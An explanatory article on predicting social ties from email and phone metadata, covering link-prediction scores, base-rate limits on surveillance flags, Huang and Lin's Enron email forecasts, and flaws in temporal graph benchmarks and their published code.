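# Predicting relationships from communication metadata and its use in surveillance

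## What communication metadata is and how ties are predicted from it

Communication metadata is the record of a communication without its content: who contacted whom, when, for how long and sometimes from where. Phone companies and email systems produce these records routinely. Together the records trace a network of relationships, which researchers, companies and governments use to infer ties that no single record contains. Computer scientists call the technique link prediction. It scores pairs of people by how likely they are to have a tie that is missing from the data or to form one later. Friend suggestions on social media work this way, and security researchers became interested in the same methods in the early 2000s.

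### From records to a network

An email has a header and a body, with a blank line between them. Resnick (2008), in *RFC 5322*, the technical standard for the format, illustrates the header with a short exchange between two invented people, John Doe and Mary Smith. John's first header contains his address, Mary's address, a subject line, the date and time to the second, and an identifier for the message. Mary's reply goes out six minutes later, and its header also carries the identifier of the message she is answering. John then writes back. Without the bodies and the subject lines, the exchange comes down to three rows:

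| From | To | Sent on 21 November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| jdoe@machine.example | mary@example.net | 09:55:06 |
| mary@example.net | jdoe@machine.example | 10:01:10 |
| jdoe@machine.example | smith@home.example | 11:00:00 |

The subject line is hard to classify as metadata or content. It is part of the header, and Microsoft's *RFC 822 Message Format* lists it there with the sender and recipient, but it often reveals what the message is about.

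A phone call leaves a similar trace. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which governs how US intelligence agencies obtain phone records, defines a call detail record as the calling and receiving numbers, the identifiers of the handset and SIM card, any calling-card number, and the time or duration of the call. The definition excludes what the callers said, the subscriber's name and address, and the location of the cell tower. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US watchdog, compares such records to the lines on a phone bill. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives a made-up example in its *Transparency Report* (2016). A Washington number, (202) 555-1234, calls (301) 555-4321, which calls (410) 555-5678. The Washington number and the 410 number have never been in contact, but both have been in contact with the 301 number.

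An analyst turns a list like this into a network by making each address or number a node and drawing a tie between two nodes when the records show contact between them. The NSA's example has three nodes and two ties. This step takes some judgement. In the emails, Mary had asked for replies at her home address, so John sent his second message there, and a program that treats each address as a person will count her as two people.

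Analysts also have to decide how much contact counts as a tie. Kossinets and Watts (2006), in *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network*, studied email among 43,553 students, faculty and staff of a large university over 355 days. They recorded only the time, sender and recipients of each message. To exclude mailing lists, they dropped every message with more than four recipients, which left about 14.6 million. They counted two people as tied only if each had written to the other at least once in the past 60 days. When they changed the window to 30 or 90 days, the average number of ties per person changed noticeably. The resulting network, and any forecast made from it, therefore depends partly on the choice of window.

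### Four prediction tasks

The problem of predicting ties took its present form in a four-page conference paper by two computer scientists in November 2003. In the full version, *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) asked which new ties will appear in a network by a later date, given a snapshot of it now. They used the same test there and in the journal version, *The Link-Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2007). A method uses all the ties from one period to rank the pairs who do not yet have one, and the researchers check the top of the ranking against the ties that appear in a later period.

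This is the task of forecasting a *new tie*, a first recorded contact between two people. Forecasting a *repeated tie*, another contact between people already in touch, is usually much easier. Someone who guesses that colleagues who emailed each other last week will do so again this week will often be right, but this doesn't help predict which strangers will make contact. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg excluded pairs who were already in touch from their test. A study that mixes the two kinds of tie can report an impressive result that comes mostly from repeated ties.

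A *hidden tie*, the kind that interests investigators, already exists but is missing from the observer's records. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg mentioned the monitoring of terrorist networks, where a method might suggest that two people are working together although nobody has seen them interact. Researchers usually test for hidden ties by deleting some known ties at random and asking the method to restore them. Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, objected that many studies use this same test when they aim to predict future ties, although a randomly deleted tie may look quite unlike one that is about to form. The test is also weak for hidden ties, because people don't choose at random which relationships to conceal. A method's ability to restore randomly deleted ties is therefore modest evidence that it can find concealed ones.

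Communication ties can end, unlike ties between scientists who have written a paper together, which are permanent. Under Kossinets and Watts's rule, a communication tie lapses when either person goes 60 days without writing to the other. A related task is to forecast the end of an allegiance, such as which member of a parliament will leave their party. The candidates in that task are individuals rather than pairs, which makes a large difference to how often a forecast comes true, because a group of a thousand people contains about half a million pairs.

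### Scoring a pair

The simplest methods are based on triadic closure, an old observation in sociology that two people with a friend in common tend to become friends. Kossinets and Watts found the same pattern in the university emails. Among students who shared no class, pairs connected through one intermediary were about 30 times as likely to start writing to each other as pairs connected through a chain of two. Sharing a class also mattered, making contact about 140 times as likely for pairs without a mutual acquaintance, but the email records alone would not have shown who was in which class.

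Write Γ(x) for the set of people with whom x has a tie, and |Γ(x)| for their number. The *common neighbours* score of a pair is the number of contacts they share:

$$CN(x,y) = |\Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)|$$

Counting shared contacts treats them all alike, which is its main defect. *Local network growth* (2026), a mathematical study of triadic closure, points out that a person who befriends someone with many friends gains many friends of friends at once. Two employees who have both written to the IT help desk share a contact, but so do most other pairs in the firm, so that contact is weak evidence of a tie.

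The *Adamic-Adar* score corrects for this. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised it to judge whether two personal home pages were related, and Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg adapted it to networks. Each shared contact z counts for less the more contacts z has. If S is the set of contacts that x and y share, and k with the subscript z is the number of contacts that z has, the score is:

$$AA(x,y) = \sum_{z \in S} \frac{1}{\log k_z}$$

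Suppose two people share two contacts, one with 4 contacts in all and the other with 100. Using natural logarithms, the first adds 1/ln 4, about 0.72, to the score, and the second adds 1/ln 100, about 0.22. The total is 0.94, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the contact with fewer ties. If both shared contacts had only 4 contacts, the score would be 1.44, whereas the common neighbours score is 2 in either case. The base of the logarithm changes the size of the scores but not their order, and the formula never divides by zero because a shared contact always has at least two ties. The discount is fairly gentle, since the second contact has 25 times as many ties as the first and still counts for 30% as much. A variant called resource allocation divides by the number of contacts instead of its logarithm, so the two contributions become 0.25 and 0.01.

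Both scores are zero for any pair without a shared contact. The *Katz* score also covers people further apart, because it adds up all the routes between them, of every length ℓ, and shrinks the weight of each route as it gets longer:

$$Katz(x,y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} \beta^{\ell} \cdot |paths^{\langle \ell \rangle}_{x,y}|$$

The analyst chooses β, a small positive number. With β = 0.005, one of the values that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried, a route through one intermediary adds 0.000025 to the score and a route through two adds 0.000000125, so 200 of the longer routes equal one of the shorter. As β gets smaller, the ranking gets closer to a ranking by number of common neighbours. A weighted version also counts how many times each pair has been in contact, which suits communication records because some pairs exchange one email and others thousands.

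Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested these scores and several others on five networks of physicists who had written papers together. They used papers from 1994 to 1996 to predict first collaborations in 1997 to 1999. A list of who wrote with whom has the same form as a record of who communicated with whom. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field. Common neighbours was right 18 to 47 times as often, and Adamic-Adar 17 to 54 times as often. Some variant of Katz did best in three of the five fields, but no method did best in all of them. In the best result, about 16% of predictions were right.

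Even that figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers scored only authors who had published at least three papers in each period, and nobody in 1996 could have known who would still be publishing three years later.

### How often a flag is right

Whether 16% is good or bad depends on the measure. The obvious one, accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct), is very misleading here. The online lecture notes Network Science Notes show this with records of contact among high-school pupils. Their model was right about 91.4% of the time, but only 7.7% of the pairs in the test had a tie, so a program that always answered "no tie" would have been right 92.3% of the time.

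Most studies therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true tie scores above a randomly chosen non-tie. It is calculated by comparing every true tie with every non-tie and taking the share of comparisons in which the true tie scores higher. *Discriminating abilities of threshold-free evaluation metrics in link prediction* (2022) gives a small example with 24 such comparisons. The true tie scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

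An investigator who receives a list of names needs to know its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true. Unlike the AUC, precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all candidates for whom the predicted thing is true. In *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods*, Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla (2015) warned that in a network with millions of nodes, a method with an AUC of 0.99 may still have very low precision. They recommended judging methods by precision across the whole ranked list. Average precision, a common summary of this, is near the base rate for a random ranking, while the AUC is 0.5.

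A hypothetical population of one million people contains about 500 billion pairs. If 5 million new ties form among them in the coming year, ten per person, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A method that catches 90% of the new ties and wrongly flags only 1% of the other pairs would have an AUC of 0.945 if its only output were flag or no flag, and most researchers would consider that a good result. But it would flag 4.5 million pairs correctly and about 5 billion wrongly, so only about 1 in 1,100 flags would be right. For even half the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the method could wrongly flag at most 1 in 111,000 of the other pairs.

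The natural reply is that nobody searches like this. Analysts start from a person they already have a reason to look at and consider only the people around that person. Contact chaining, the collection of records outward from one phone number, follows the same logic. Narrowing the search does raise the base rate, and Yang and colleagues published counts that show by how much. In a network of condensed-matter physicists, they counted 4,955 non-ties for every new tie among all possible pairs. Among pairs two steps apart, meaning people with a shared contact, there were 214,616 non-ties and 1,196 new ties, about 179 to one. Give the imaginary method the same 90% and 1% on each set:

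| Candidates | New ties | Non-ties | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs among one million people | 5 million | 500 billion | 4.5 million | 5 billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| All pairs of physicists | 29,898 | 148.2 million | 26,908 | 1.48 million | 1 in 56 |
| Physicists two steps apart | 1,196 | 214,616 | 1,076 | 2,146 | 1 in 3 |

A person could work through a list in which one in three predictions is correct, so the reply has merit. Quoting the population-wide figure against every use of link prediction overstates the case.

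But the last row assumes that the method works as well on the near pairs as on everyone, which is almost certainly false. Most pairs in a large network are far apart and easy to dismiss. Among strangers with a mutual friend, those who will speak look very much like those who never will. When Yang and colleagues removed every non-tie at two steps from their physics test, the AUC of two different methods moved by only 0.2%. A high AUC over all pairs is therefore almost no evidence of how well a method works on the pairs an analyst would examine, and the choice of non-ties for a test (its *negative samples*) can largely decide the result. In Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's condensed-matter data, 5,145 pairs had a co-author in common and 190 of them went on to collaborate, so random picks among them would be right 3.7% of the time. The best methods, free to choose from all pairs, were right on 92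 of 1,150 predictions, or 8%, which is far below one in three.

Searching only among friends of friends also misses new ties between people who have no contact in common. In the five physics networks, between 71% and 83% of new collaborations joined people who had no co-author in common. On Facebook, by contrast, 92% of new friendships were between friends of friends, according to a lecture slide hosted by the University of Padua. An analyst working with an unfamiliar set of records will often not know which of these two cases it resembles.

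## The Enron emails: forecasting who will write to whom

Companies rarely let outsiders see their email records, so researchers long had little real office communication to study. In 2003, the US government published the mailboxes of about 150 people at Enron, a Houston energy company that had filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after news came out that it had overstated its profits for years. Computer scientists soon used the emails to test whether past contact can forecast future contact, and in 2009 two researchers presented such forecasts as a tool for surveillance.

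### How the emails became public

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity and gas markets, collected the emails while investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states. FERC explained in its *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) that it was publishing them because the public should be able to see the evidence behind its decisions. It had first invited objections, and eighteen companies and organisations replied, but Enron did not.

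On 26 March 2003 FERC put more than 1.6 million Enron emails online, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013). They contained social security numbers, bank records and evidence of at least one affair, and most of the people they mentioned had done nothing wrong. Two days later Enron asked FERC to remove some of the material. FERC (2003) acknowledged in a public notice that worried employees had also phoned its hotline. On 7 April a federal appeals court ordered FERC to take the emails off its website, and FERC did so the same day. Companies and individuals then asked it to withhold 124,697 documents permanently, and its staff took about ten months to review them. The counts in FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) add up to about 29,000 documents withheld and 95,600 put back.

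FERC had posted the emails in a format that researchers could not use, so Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the institute SRI International were then building a software assistant, funded by the US military's research agency, and needed real email to test it on. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw archive. Some were in folders that software had generated, and about 200,000 messages remained after further cleaning. William Cohen, who distributed the archive from Carnegie Mellon, compared working on it to studying yeast, which biologists use because they already know it so well.

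The archive also attracted people interested in intelligence work. Keila and Skillicorn (2005) argued in *Structure in the Enron Email Dataset* that it was similar to the messages that the Echelon system intercepted for the United States and its allies. The archive held mail on many subjects from a large and open-ended group of people, a few of whom were apparently involved in crimes. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded another early study, *Communication networks from the Enron email corpus*, by Diesner, Frantz and Carley.

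Researchers still test new prediction models on the Enron emails, and sellers of legal software use them for demonstrations. Ball (2025), who worked as a forensic examiner for plaintiffs in an Enron case, doubts in *Still on Dial-Up* that anyone will ever release a comparable archive, because privacy law has become much stricter. He also objects that the data predate smartphones and workplace chat. This matters for forecasting too, since colleagues now use email for a smaller share of their communication.

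### One forecast for each pair

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had asked whether two scientists who had never worked together would do so. Huang and Lin (2009) pointed out in *The Time-Series Link Prediction Problem with Applications in Communication Surveillance* that an analyst watching a fixed group of people instead wants to know whether two of them are in touch now or will be next month, regardless of past contact. So Huang and Lin kept repeated ties in their test and the monthly counts that earlier methods threw away.

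The researchers used the 21,254 emails that 151 people at Enron, mainly senior managers, sent to one another between May 1999 and June 2002. For each of the 38 months, they built a network that linked two people if either had written to the other, and they recorded how often. They used each run of 13 consecutive months to forecast who would be in touch in the following month, which gave 25 test months. They left the last three out of their averages because those months had ten links or fewer.

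For the static scores, Huang and Lin merged the 13 months into one network and ranked the pairs by common neighbours, Adamic-Adar, Katz and three other scores. Merging discards the timing, so two people who exchanged twenty emails a year ago look the same as two who exchanged twenty last month.

The time-series method does the reverse. It ignores the rest of the network and treats each pair's 13 monthly counts as a series of its own, much as a shop might treat its monthly sales. Huang and Lin fitted a standard statistical model called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) to each series. An ARIMA model can draw on recent values, on the changes between months and on its own recent errors. They tried 32 combinations of these for each pair and kept the one with the best fit, after a penalty for complexity. The combination they kept most often for October 2001 amounts to an exponentially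 weighted moving average:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t + \alpha\,(x_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

Here xₜ is the number of emails the pair exchanged in month t, x̂ₜ is the forecast for that month, and α is a number, usually between 0 and 1, estimated from the pair's history. Suppose the forecast for September was 4 emails, the pair exchanged 10, and α is 0.5. The forecast for October is then 7. Each new count moves the forecast part of the way towards it, and older months have less and less influence.

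A pair's score is the probability that the count will be greater than one, given the forecast and its margin of error. Huang and Lin showed two pairs that the static methods would have treated almost identically. The time-series method gave one a score of 0.53 for October 2001 and the other about 0.39. Only the first pair wrote to each other that month.

The hybrids multiply a static score by the time-series score. One complication is that the time-series method gives a score of zero to every pair without past contact, and multiplying by zero would erase whatever the static score had found. Huang and Lin therefore added half of the smallest non-zero score, m, to each side first:

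$$S(x,y) = \left(S_{static}(x,y) + \frac{m_{static}}{2}\right)\left(S_{time}(x,y) + \frac{m_{time}}{2}\right)$$

The average AUCs over the 22 months, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were as follows:

| Method | Alone | Multiplied by the time-series score |
|---|---|---|
| Katz | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.863 | 0.907 |
| Common neighbours | 0.854 | 0.905 |
| Time series | 0.842 | – |
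| Last month's message count | 0.770 | – |
| Preferential attachment (product of the two people's numbers of contacts) | 0.701 | 0.854 |

Katz had the highest AUC of the single methods in 21 of the 22 months. Huang and Lin found it fairly surprising that the time-series method did about as well as common neighbours and Adamic-Adar, since it uses no information about anyone outside the pair. Every static score improved when they combined it with the time series, but Katz improved by only half a percent. Weekly forecasts scored slightly higher, with Katz averaging 0.930 over 118 weeks and the Katz hybrid 0.934.

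Katz probably gained so little because it already contained most of the information in the time series. It counts the direct route between two people as well as the indirect ones, and with β at 0.005 one past tie weighs as much as 200 shared contacts, more than any two people in a group of 151 could have. Common neighbours and Adamic-Adar ignore the direct tie. How much the direct route counts in a dense network depends on β, though Huang and Lin expected it to count for little. In their own figures for October 2001, Katz had the strongest correlation with the time-series scores of any of the six static scores, at 0.74.

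### How much of the accuracy is habit

October 2001 was the busiest month in the archive, with 530 ties. The 151 people form 11,325 possible pairs, so the base rate was 4.7%. This is roughly ten times the highest base rate in Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's physics networks, so ties among managers in one company are comparatively easy to forecast.

About 70% of the month's ties joined people who had already been in touch during the previous 13 months. On these the time-series method did better than any of the static scores, including Katz. On the other 30% it did no better than chance, because all pairs without past contact had the same score of zero. Huang and Lin also reported how many pairs each type of ARIMA model fitted best, and those counts add up to 1,019 pairs with past contact. From this it is possible to work out approximately how the month's ties were distributed:

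| Pairs | Number | In touch in October 2001 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact in the previous 13 months | 1,019 | about 370 | 36% |
| No contact in the previous 13 months | 10,306 | about 160 | 1.5% |
| All pairs | 11,325 | 530 | 4.7% |

The true share in the second row is a little higher, because the row includes some people who had sent and received nothing in the archive for 13 months, and Huang and Lin did not try to forecast for them.

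A simple rule that flags every pair with any contact in the past 13 months would have caught about 70% of the ties in October and wrongly flagged about 6% of the pairs who had no contact that month, for an AUC of about 0.82. The ARIMA forecasts scored 0.80 that month. Because the 70% is a rough figure, the difference is too small to be meaningful. But the comparison suggests that most of the ARIMA method's accuracy came from knowing whether a pair had written to each other before.

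Huang and Lin didn't report Katz's AUC on new ties alone, but we can estimate it roughly because an AUC is an average over all the true ties. If Katz ranked every pair with past contact above the rest, in no particular order, a repeated tie would outrank about 97% of the silent pairs. For Katz to score 0.888 overall in October, its AUC on new ties would then have to be about 0.7, or lower if it ordered the pairs with past contact better than randomly. That is better than guessing, but much lower than a reader would expect from the average of 0.900.

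The habits that help predict who will write to whom are also fairly recent. Katz reached 0.894 with only three months of history, and the time-series method did no better with 20 months than with eight.

For the surveillance that Huang and Lin had in mind, this is a serious limitation. One of their examples was the search for hidden ties in a terrorist network. In the Enron test, by contrast, the forecaster had the complete record of everything up to the previous month. People who conceal their contact this month have probably concealed it in earlier months too, and then there is no series to extrapolate. (Other researchers have deleted ties from the Enron network and tried to restore them, which is closer to the investigator's problem.)

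### The network during the collapse

Past contact predicts future contact less well when circumstances change. The time-series method and the method of repeating last month's counts both had their worst month in August 2001, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.69 respectively. Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned that month, and the number of pairs in touch rose from 228 to 368. In October the company disclosed a $618 million loss and the US financial regulator opened an inquiry.

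Diesner and colleagues found that during the crisis, employees who had not been in contact before began writing to each other, and messages bypassed the formal chain of command. Murshed, Uddin and Hossain (2010), in *Understanding Communication Network Cohesiveness During Organizational Crisis*, looked for cliques, groups of at least three people who are all in touch with one another. They counted two people as in touch only if each had written to the other and they had exchanged at least six emails that month. The number of people in cliques rose from 8 in August 2001 to 26 in September and 88 in October, then fell to 3 in December, when Enron went bankrupt.

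The rise looks less dramatic given that the number of active people also grew, from 37 in August to 323 in October. The share of them in cliques was 31% in March, 22% in August and 27% in October. Most of the jump therefore reflects many more people sending much more email. Some of the growth may not be real, since people delete old messages, which may make the earlier months look quieter than they were. Murshed and colleagues made no claim about cause. They also tested whether people increasingly became friends with their friends' friends, and found no consistent pattern.

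Two other researchers, Collingsworth and Menezes, reported a sharper change. According to Discover's *Enron E-mails May Reveal Pre-Crisis Patterns at Large Companies*, they looked at who exchanged messages, ignoring the content, and found that the number of cliques rose from 100 to almost 800 about a month before the collapse in December. Menezes thought that employees under stress start talking directly to the people they feel comfortable with. The finding has attracted interest as a possible early warning, but Enron had already publicly announced its loss by early November, when the jump occurred. Data from a single company also can't show how often such a jump happens in firms that stay healthy.

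### Flagging unlikely contacts

Huang and Lin also suggested using their forecasts to find unexpected contacts. The idea comes from *The Case For Anomalous Link Discovery* (2005), in which Rattigan and Jensen blamed the low base rate for the poor performance of many prediction models, but argued that the same simple models can be quite useful for another task. The analyst looks up the probability the model had given each contact that did occur, and examines the least likely ones. In the Enron network, this cuts the candidates for October 2001 from 11,325 pairs to 530.

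Huang and Lin proposed the same for email within an organisation and for traffic between computers, where an improbable connection might come from an intruder. They didn't test the idea, and their AUCs don't measure whether unlikely emails are suspicious.

The October 2001 figures give some idea of the workload. The time-series method gave a score of zero to every pair without past contact, so it would have marked all 160 or so new ties, 30% of the month's total, as maximally unlikely. A static score or a hybrid could at least rank them, putting the pairs with no acquaintances in common at the top. But managers had an obvious innocent reason that month to write to people they did not usually write to. The method produces the most flags when a whole organisation's behaviour changes, which is also when an investigator can learn least from an unusual email about the two people who exchanged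 it.

False alarms are also harder to identify, and more harmful, when a model flags anomalies than when it forecasts contact. If a model wrongly forecasts that two people will be in touch, next month's records show the mistake, and usually nobody suffers from it. A flagged anomaly did happen and was improbable, but the metadata can't show whether it was improper, so somebody has to read the emails or question the people involved. If ten of the 160 new ties had concerned the fraud, checking all 160 would have exposed the correspondence of 150 other pairs. Without those checks, the mistaken suspicions would have stayed on file.

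*The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* (Aven, 2015) compared the emails of people on corrupt projects at Enron with those of people on legitimate ones. The members of corrupt projects wrote to one another less, and fewer of their ties ran in both directions. The longer they stayed on a project, the more their behaviour resembled everyone else's. A system that looks for surprising emails would tend to miss people who are writing fewer of them, and one that learns each pair's habits would have less and less to detect as the project went on. Some of the relevant contact would also leave no email. Vincent Kaminski, a former Enron manager who had warned against some of the company's practices, told MIT Technology Review that the abbreviation LTOL, for "let's take this offline", became popular in the years after the scandal.

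## Current AI models on benchmarks of email, messages and votes

Huang and Lin made one forecast a month for each pair of Enron managers. Newer programs, called temporal graph models, use the time of every message to estimate how likely one person is to contact another at a given moment. Researchers compare them on a standard suite of 13 datasets that includes the Enron emails. Many of the scores look excellent, but they depend heavily on which pairs without a tie the researchers choose for the test, and the scores on voting records are fairly poor.

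### How a model scores a pair

A temporal graph model starts from a stream of events, each with a sender, a recipient and a time, like the three rows for John Doe and Mary Smith's emails. To estimate whether Ann will write to Dan at a certain moment, it may use only earlier events.

*Towards Better Dynamic Graph Learning* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced DyGFormer, which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. The model first lists the past contacts of two people, say Ann and Dan, in order of time. For each entry it records how long ago the contact happened and how often that person appears in each list. Suppose Ann's list is Ben, Carla, Ben, and Dan's is Carla, Carla, Ben, Eve. Ben gets (2, 1) because he appears twice in Ann's list and once in Dan's. Carla gets (1, 2) and Eve gets (0, 1).

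These counts contain the information in the common neighbours score, along with how often each shared contact occurred. They also show any past contact between Ann and Dan, since each would then appear in the other's list. But DyGFormer uses only the two lists, so unlike the Adamic-Adar score, it cannot directly account for how many other people Ben is in touch with.

DyGFormer then cuts each history into blocks of consecutive contacts and passes the blocks from both histories together to a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Longer histories get larger blocks, which keeps computation roughly constant. The Transformer produces a list of numbers for each person, and a small final network turns the two lists into one score. Training adjusts the model's parameters until real contacts tend to get high scores and made-up contacts low ones.

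Other models differ mainly in how they represent past contacts. TPNet, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, summarises the time-ordered routes that connect two people through others, so it is loosely related to the Katz score.

### What a tie records in each dataset

Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, put the suite together from seven datasets already in use and six new ones. Much of it has little to do with people contacting each other. It includes edits to Wikipedia pages, songs that listeners played, flights between airports and trade in farm products. Five of the sets bear on messages and votes:

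| Dataset | Nodes | What a tie records | Test ties that repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 184 employees | One sent the other an email | 98.3% |
| UCI | 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine | One sent the other a message on a site like Facebook | 82.1% |
| Canadian Parliament | 734 members | Both voted yes on the same bill that year | 52.4% |
| US legislators | 225 senators | They co-sponsored a bill in that two-year Congress | 77.2% |
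| UN votes | 201 countries | Both voted yes on the same item that year | 100.0% |

The last column comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, who measured it on the released files. Only about 320 of the roughly 18,800 events in the Enron test period join people with no earlier tie, so the benchmark barely tests the prediction of first contacts.

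In the three political sets, a tie is much weaker evidence of a relationship than an email is. In the UN set, two countries get a tie for a year if they both voted yes on even one item in the General Assembly. The set contains 31,516 different country pairs, counting each direction separately, so at least 78% of all possible pairs, including rivals, have voted yes together at some point. Members of the Canadian Parliament usually vote with their party, so many of their ties probably show only that two people belonged to the same party. The US set records co-sponsored bills instead of votes. Co-sponsoring a bill takes more deliberate effort than voting for one, but over half of all pairs of senators have done so together, including pairs who had little else in common.

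None of the datasets includes details about the people in it, so the models have no information about party, seniority or department. The Canadian results therefore can't show whether a model could identify a member who is about to change parties.

### Why the non-ties decide the score

A network has too many unconnected pairs to test them all, so researchers match each real event with one negative sample, an event that did not happen. They then report average precision, on which random guessing scores about 50 out of 100 because half the test cases are real events.

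The usual test creates false examples, called random negatives, by keeping the real sender and time and replacing the recipient with someone at random. These are easy to spot because most people keep writing to the same few contacts, and a randomly chosen recipient is usually a stranger. Poursafaei and colleagues showed this with EdgeBank, a program that learns nothing. It keeps a list of every pair that has been in contact and predicts contact only for pairs on the list. One version keeps all pairs forever, and another drops those outside a recent window. Against random negatives, EdgeBank scores 90.4 on Wikipedia edits and 83.5 on the Enron emails. DyGFormer scores 92.5 on Enron, about nine points higher than EdgeBank.

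EdgeBank can predict only ties it has already recorded. *Base3* (2025), which combines several simple rules of this kind, notes that another one, PopTrack, can predict new ties to a small extent because it scores recipients by how popular they have been.

Poursafaei and colleagues proposed two harder tests. *Historical negatives* are pairs who were in contact earlier but are not in contact now. *Inductive negatives* are pairs who first made contact during the test period and are likewise not in contact now. Having been in touch before no longer gives the answer away, and the model has to work out when an existing relationship will become active again. Zhang and colleagues report the following average precision for DyGFormer:

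| Dataset | Random negatives | Historical negatives | Inductive negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 92.5 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| UCI messages | 95.7 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| Canadian Parliament | 62.0 | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| US legislators | 71.1 | 85.3 | 81.3 |

On email and messages, most of the models' apparent skill came from distinguishing pairs who had been in contact before from pairs who had not. When the negative examples are instead pairs who had interacted before but did not do so at the time being tested, DyGFormer still does clearly better than guessing. On Wikipedia edits, though, it scores 76.0, compared with 73.4 for EdgeBank, a baseline that memorizes past interactions.

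Even the harder tests are much easier than real use, because half of their cases are real ties. If a model catches 90% of ties and wrongly flags 10% of non-ties, nine out of ten of its flags would be correct on such a test, but only about three out of ten would be correct at Enron's base rate of 4.7% for October 2001.

### The voting results

On the Canadian Parliament data, DyGFormer scores only about 12 points above random guessing, whichever type of negative is used. On UN votes it scored 60.8 against historical negatives and 51.9, close to chance, against inductive ones. Its AUC on UN votes against random negatives was 0.57. The US results are better but vary by about four points between training runs. They are also higher against historical negatives than against random ones, so historical negatives are not always harder.

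These datasets are poorly suited to such models. They have one time step for each year or Congress, 14 in Canada and 12 in the United States, whereas the Enron emails have more than 22,000 distinct times. About 48% of the Canadian test ties join members with no earlier tie, and past contacts help little in predicting those. In the UN dataset, nearly all pairs of countries have voted together before, so past votes do not distinguish ties from non-ties. Some of the randomly generated non-ties may also be real ties, because the procedure swaps in another country, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe any step that excludes countries that voted the same way that year.

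The models do worst on people who were absent from the training data. When at least one person in a pair was new, DyGFormer scored 54.5 on the Canadian Parliament, 54.3 on the US Senate and 55.9 on the UN, all against random negatives. On the same test, it scored 89.6 on Enron and 94.6 on the student messages. A newcomer at a firm soon starts sending emails, but a newly elected member has no record to extrapolate from.

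### Errors in the published code

Zhang and colleagues also found mistakes in the code behind several well-known results, and some of these mistakes affected the voting datasets most. TPNet's code scores events in batches and adds each batch to its memory before starting the next. In the Canadian data, every vote in a year has the same date, so the code could use some of a year's ties to predict others from the same year. After the correction, TPNet's results changed by more than the researchers' tolerance on four datasets (the three political ones and UN trade), all with time steps of a year or longer.

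DyGFormer had a subtler problem. The program pads shorter histories with blanks so that all the histories in a batch have the same length, and it processed real and made-up contacts in separate batches. The model could therefore use the number of blanks as a clue to whether a contact was real. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed length instead and retrained the model on six datasets, including Enron, UCI and the Canadian Parliament. The US and UN figures for DyGFormer come from earlier published runs.

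Researchers' claims that their new model is the best are fairly weak evidence in this field. In May, *Forget Less, Generalize More* (Chang, Giurcaneanu and colleagues, 2026) reported that its model, DSRD, consistently achieved state-of-the-art results on 14 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that DSRD's program sometimes mixed up the histories of different people in a batch. After they corrected this and retrained the model, its average rank was 7.4 among 13 methods, behind TPNet, DyGFormer and three older models. In October, *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that its own model had the best average rank in every link-prediction setting on 12 datasets. Zhang and colleagues reported the best overall rank for their own model in the same month, but they published their code and marked every change they had made to other people's programs.

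### How the usual test hides activity

In their main result, Zhang and colleagues proved that training with random negatives rewards a model only for predicting whom a sender writes to, not whether the sender writes to anyone at all. This explains part of the drop in performance between the random and the historical test.

The proof starts from a general fact about programs that learn to separate real examples from fake ones. The best possible score for an example x is the logarithm of how common it is among the real ones, divided by how common it is among the fakes:

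$$score(x) = \log \frac{p_{real}(x)}{p_{fake}(x)}$$

Write p(u,t) for the probability that a contact comes from sender u at time t, and π(v) for the probability that u then chooses recipient v. A real contact has probability p(u,t) times π(v). A random negative keeps the same sender and time and draws the recipient from some fixed distribution q(v), so its probability is p(u,t) times q(v). Therefore:

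$$score(u,v,t) = \log \frac{p(u,t)\,\pi(v)}{p(u,t)\,q(v)} = \log \pi(v) - \log q(v)$$

The term p(u,t) has cancelled, and with it all information about how active the sender is.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible recipients, Ann sends 90 emails a day, a third of them to Carla, and Ben sends 10, eight of them to Dan. A perfectly trained model gives Ann and Carla a score of log(0.33/0.01), about 3.5, and Ben and Dan a score of log(0.8/0.01), about 4.4. It ranks Ben and Dan higher, although Ann writes to Carla 30 times a day and Ben writes to Dan eight times. Adding the logarithm of each sender's daily total gives 8.0 for Ann and Carla and 6.7 for Ben and Dan, which is the right order.

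With historical negatives, the fake pair usually has a different sender from the real one, so activity becomes a useful clue instead of cancelling out. A neural network trained on random negatives may well pick up some information about activity, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but its training does not reward it for doing so.

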